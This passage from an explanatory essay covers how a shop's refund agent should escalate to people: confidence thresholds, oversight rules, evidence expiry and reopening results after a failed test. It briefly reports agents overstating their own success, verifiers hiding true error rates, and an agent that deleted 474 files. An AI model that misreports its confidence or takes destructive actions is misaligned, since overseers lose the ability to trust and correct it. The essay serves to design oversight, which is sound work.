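*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the best threshold from the cost of a person's time and the cost of an error. Suppose a clerk's check takes six minutes and costs $4. If the agent is right with probability *p*, paying without a check costs an average of (1 − *p*) times the loss from a wrong refund. This is less than $4 when:

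> *p* > 1 − $4 ÷ loss from a wrong refund

For a $40 refund, the threshold is 90%. For the $686 refund, it is 99.4%.

The calculation assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, and agents' own estimates usually aren't. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted 77% success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence was consistently too high but still helped to rank results. The shop could use the scores to decide which refunds a clerk checks first, but it shouldn't assume that nine in ten refunds with a score of 90% are right.

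A common remedy is to set the threshold from past results. The shop could take 200 refunds with known outcomes, sort them by score, and choose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the accepted refunds were wrong. Zhou and Wang tested this method on synthetic data in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026). With 200 known cases and an error limit of 5%, the true error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials.

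The method fails so often because the error rate among 200 cases is only an estimate, and the true rate can easily be higher. Trying many thresholds also makes it more likely that the chosen one looks good only by luck.

A certified threshold accounts for both problems because it requires the upper confidence limit on the error rate, not just the observed rate, to be within the budget. With 200 known cases and an allowed 10% chance of exceeding the budget, the best method Zhou and Wang tested needs at least 73 accepted cases without an error to certify a 10% error rate, and 149 to certify a 5% rate. Many of these cases are needed because the method searches for a threshold. If the shop chose one threshold before looking at any results, 22 error-free cases would be enough for the 10% rate and 45 for the 5% rate.

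Even a certified threshold depends on future cases resembling the known ones. In further synthetic trials, Zhou and Wang set thresholds on three groups of cases and applied them to three unfamiliar groups. The certified thresholds exceeded their error budgets in 9% to 30% of trials, compared with at most 1% when the known cases included every group. Setting a separate threshold for each known group and using the strictest one mostly solved the problem. But with the best method and a 10% error budget, it also cut the share of cases accepted automatically from 62% to 2%.

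Zhou and Wang's real data came from detectors of unusual machine sounds and AI-generated images, not from agents, so the failure rates don't apply to refunds. But the statistical problem can affect any score. For example, a threshold set on card refunds may be wrong for refunds to bank accounts.

*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) tested confidence thresholds on agents. At a threshold of 0.5, 250 of the 251 decisions the agent made alone were valid. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut the share of decisions it made alone from 69% to 44%. The paper describes these as results from particular runs, not guarantees. Even if the 251 decisions were a random sample, the true error rate could be almost 2%.

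*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) concludes that when no threshold is good enough, the system should not process documents on its own, and nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) points out that sending every task to human experts always meets the quality requirement, although it automates nothing.

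### A sample rule for the refund agent

Low confidence is only one reason for an agent to involve a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask for help if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a limit. Any one of these is enough, so even a very confident agent would have to ask before making a payment above the limit.

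The sample rule below uses the refund amount and whether the shop can reverse the refund, but not the agent's confidence. The shop can cancel store credit until the customer spends it, but it can't rely on getting back money it has already sent. The numbers are invented, and another business would need different ones.

1. Every refund starts as "unconfirmed". Only the required checks can change this to "confirmed" or "failed", and the agent can't edit the status. A missing record or a check that doesn't finish leaves the refund unconfirmed.

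2. The total refunded on an order, including store credit, determines the checks:

| Total on the order | Before the refund goes out | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $500, unspent store credit | The gateway checks the order number and amount | A program compares every credit with its order the next day |
| Up to $500, money or spent credit | The gateway also checks the payee and any earlier refunds | A program compares every refund with the system of record the next day and after 30 days; a clerk checks 100 random refunds a month against the original messages and orders |
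| $500.01 to $5,000 | A named manager approves the order and the amount | The same program checks every refund, and so does a clerk; an outside accountant confirms ten a quarter with the payment company and the customers |
| Above $5,000 | Two named managers approve the order and the amount | The same, except that the accountant confirms every refund |

3. Evidence expires:

| Evidence | When it expires |
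|---|---|
| Next-day reading of the payments ledger | After 30 days, when the program reads the ledger again |
| Unused approval | After seven days, or at once if the order or amount changes |
| Passed test of the approval rule | After 24 hours, or at once if the gateway, model or payment connection changes |
| A model judge's measured catch and false-alarm rates | After three months, or at once if the judge's model or prompt or the refund agent changes |
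| Outside accountant's report | After a year, or at once if the approval process changes |

4. If the last passed test of the approval rule has expired, refunds above $500 wait. Smaller ones continue if the gateway can still read the amounts and earlier refunds.

5. Nobody may raise a limit or drop a check to clear a backlog or to make a failed test pass. The head of finance can change the rule for future refunds and has to record the reason.

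Most refunds will be unconfirmed at any given time, because the program can't finish its checks until 30 days have passed. The wait doesn't delay customers' money, but managers shouldn't count a refund as correctly completed until it is confirmed. They should watch the number still unconfirmed after 31 days, which should be close to zero.

The random sample matters because the automatic checks can't measure how many errors they miss. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) examined systems in which a verifier decides which of a model's answers to accept. The error rate measured through the verifier stayed at 3% while the true rate rose as high as 32%. The paper recommends regularly checking a small sample against independent labels. At 100 refunds a month, the clerk checks 300 a quarter. If none of them is wrong, the shop can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its small refunds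 are wrong.

Expiry dates are for evidence that was right when recorded but may since have gone out of date. The practitioner whose agent deleted 474 files returned to another project after a month, and the notes listed 14 code repositories that still needed converting. A two-minute check found that some had nothing left to convert and that several new repositories were missing from the list. The rule for medical laboratories is stricter. eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, the section of the US federal regulations on how clinical laboratories run their tests, forbids using testing materials after their expiry date.

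### Reopening past results

Suppose the shop tests its approval rule every morning at 9:00, and on 12 March an unapproved $686 test refund goes through. Fixing the rule isn't enough, because real refunds may also have gone through without approval since the last passed test.

US laboratories that test patients' samples face the same problem. They generally run control samples with known results at least once each day they test, and the controls must give acceptable results before the laboratory reports any patient's result. If a control fails, federal regulations (eCFR) require the laboratory to evaluate all patient results from the failed run and since the last acceptable run. The laboratory doesn't have to repeat every test, but it must find out whether the fault affected the results.

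The shop can follow four steps:

1. Stop. The gateway holds every refund above $500, or every refund if it can't read amounts reliably. Somebody saves the logs and the configuration before anyone changes them.
2. Reopen. Every refund since the last passed test becomes unconfirmed again, including those that had already passed other checks.
3. Correct. A programmer repairs the fault, and staff deal with its consequences. A manager reviews each unapproved refund and records that review with its real date.
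4. Retest. The full set of known-bad and known-good refunds has to give the right results, including the case that failed, before the gateway releases anything.

The shop has to reopen about 330 refunds if it tests daily, and up to 10,000 if it tests monthly. If the fault was in the approval rule, a program can quickly check either batch against the approval log, and a clerk has to review only the few refunds above $500. If the fault was in the model that reads customers' messages, a clerk might have to reread all the messages. At six minutes per refund, that would take 33 hours for 330 refunds and 1,000 hours for 10,000.

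The last passed test is the right starting point only if it could have detected the fault. If the tests never covered store credit, a pass on 11 March is no evidence about store credit, and the shop has to go back to the day the agent first got that tool. It should also look for brief faults that began and ended between two tests, such as an hour when the ledger was unavailable.

The repair can contain a mistake too. After the satellite counts turned out to be wrong, the researchers corrected their definitions by reading the catalogue's documentation, but they still misread two codes. The checks they had added to prevent another error didn't detect this, and wrong counts were published a second time. The problem was found only when the source was read line by line. As with the original rule, someone other than the author should compare the corrected rule with the refund policy.

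### Delay, cost and reviewers' fatigue

Checks before payment delay customers, while checks afterwards mostly take staff time. The sample rule therefore does most human checks on small refunds after payment, and requires approval before payment only for refunds above $500. If a failed test stops large refunds, one or two customers a day will have to wait. After a day, a manager could check those orders herself and pay the refunds directly through the payment company, as long as she logs each payment and the usual later checks still apply.

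Having a clerk check all 10,000 refunds would cost $40,000 a month. If 100 refunds are wrong and average $40, the shop would spend ten times the $4,000 it could save. Checking 100 random refunds and all 40 large ones costs $560. This comparison is too simple for faults that could spread or cause lasting harm, since one broken rule can affect thousands of refunds. But a daily automatic test protects against such faults for much less money than a clerk who reads everything.

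A strict error limit can also create more work than reviewers can handle. *Careful Judge* (2026) kept the error rate below 5% on one benchmark by sending 50.8% of cases to people, while other methods sent up to 95%. At the 50.8% rate, the shop's clerks would have to spend more than 500 hours a month reviewing 5,080 refunds, and they would probably start approving refunds without reading them properly.

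*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* treats reviewers' capacity as a fixed limit when choosing a threshold. It also recommends measuring how often reviewers accept the machine's errors, how often they change correct results, how long each review takes and how many cases they leave unresolved. The paper is theoretical and reports none of these measurements. The known-bad refunds that test the manager's attention would also test the clerk's. If she misses more of them as her queue grows, the managers should send her fewer small refunds but keep sending her every refund above $500.
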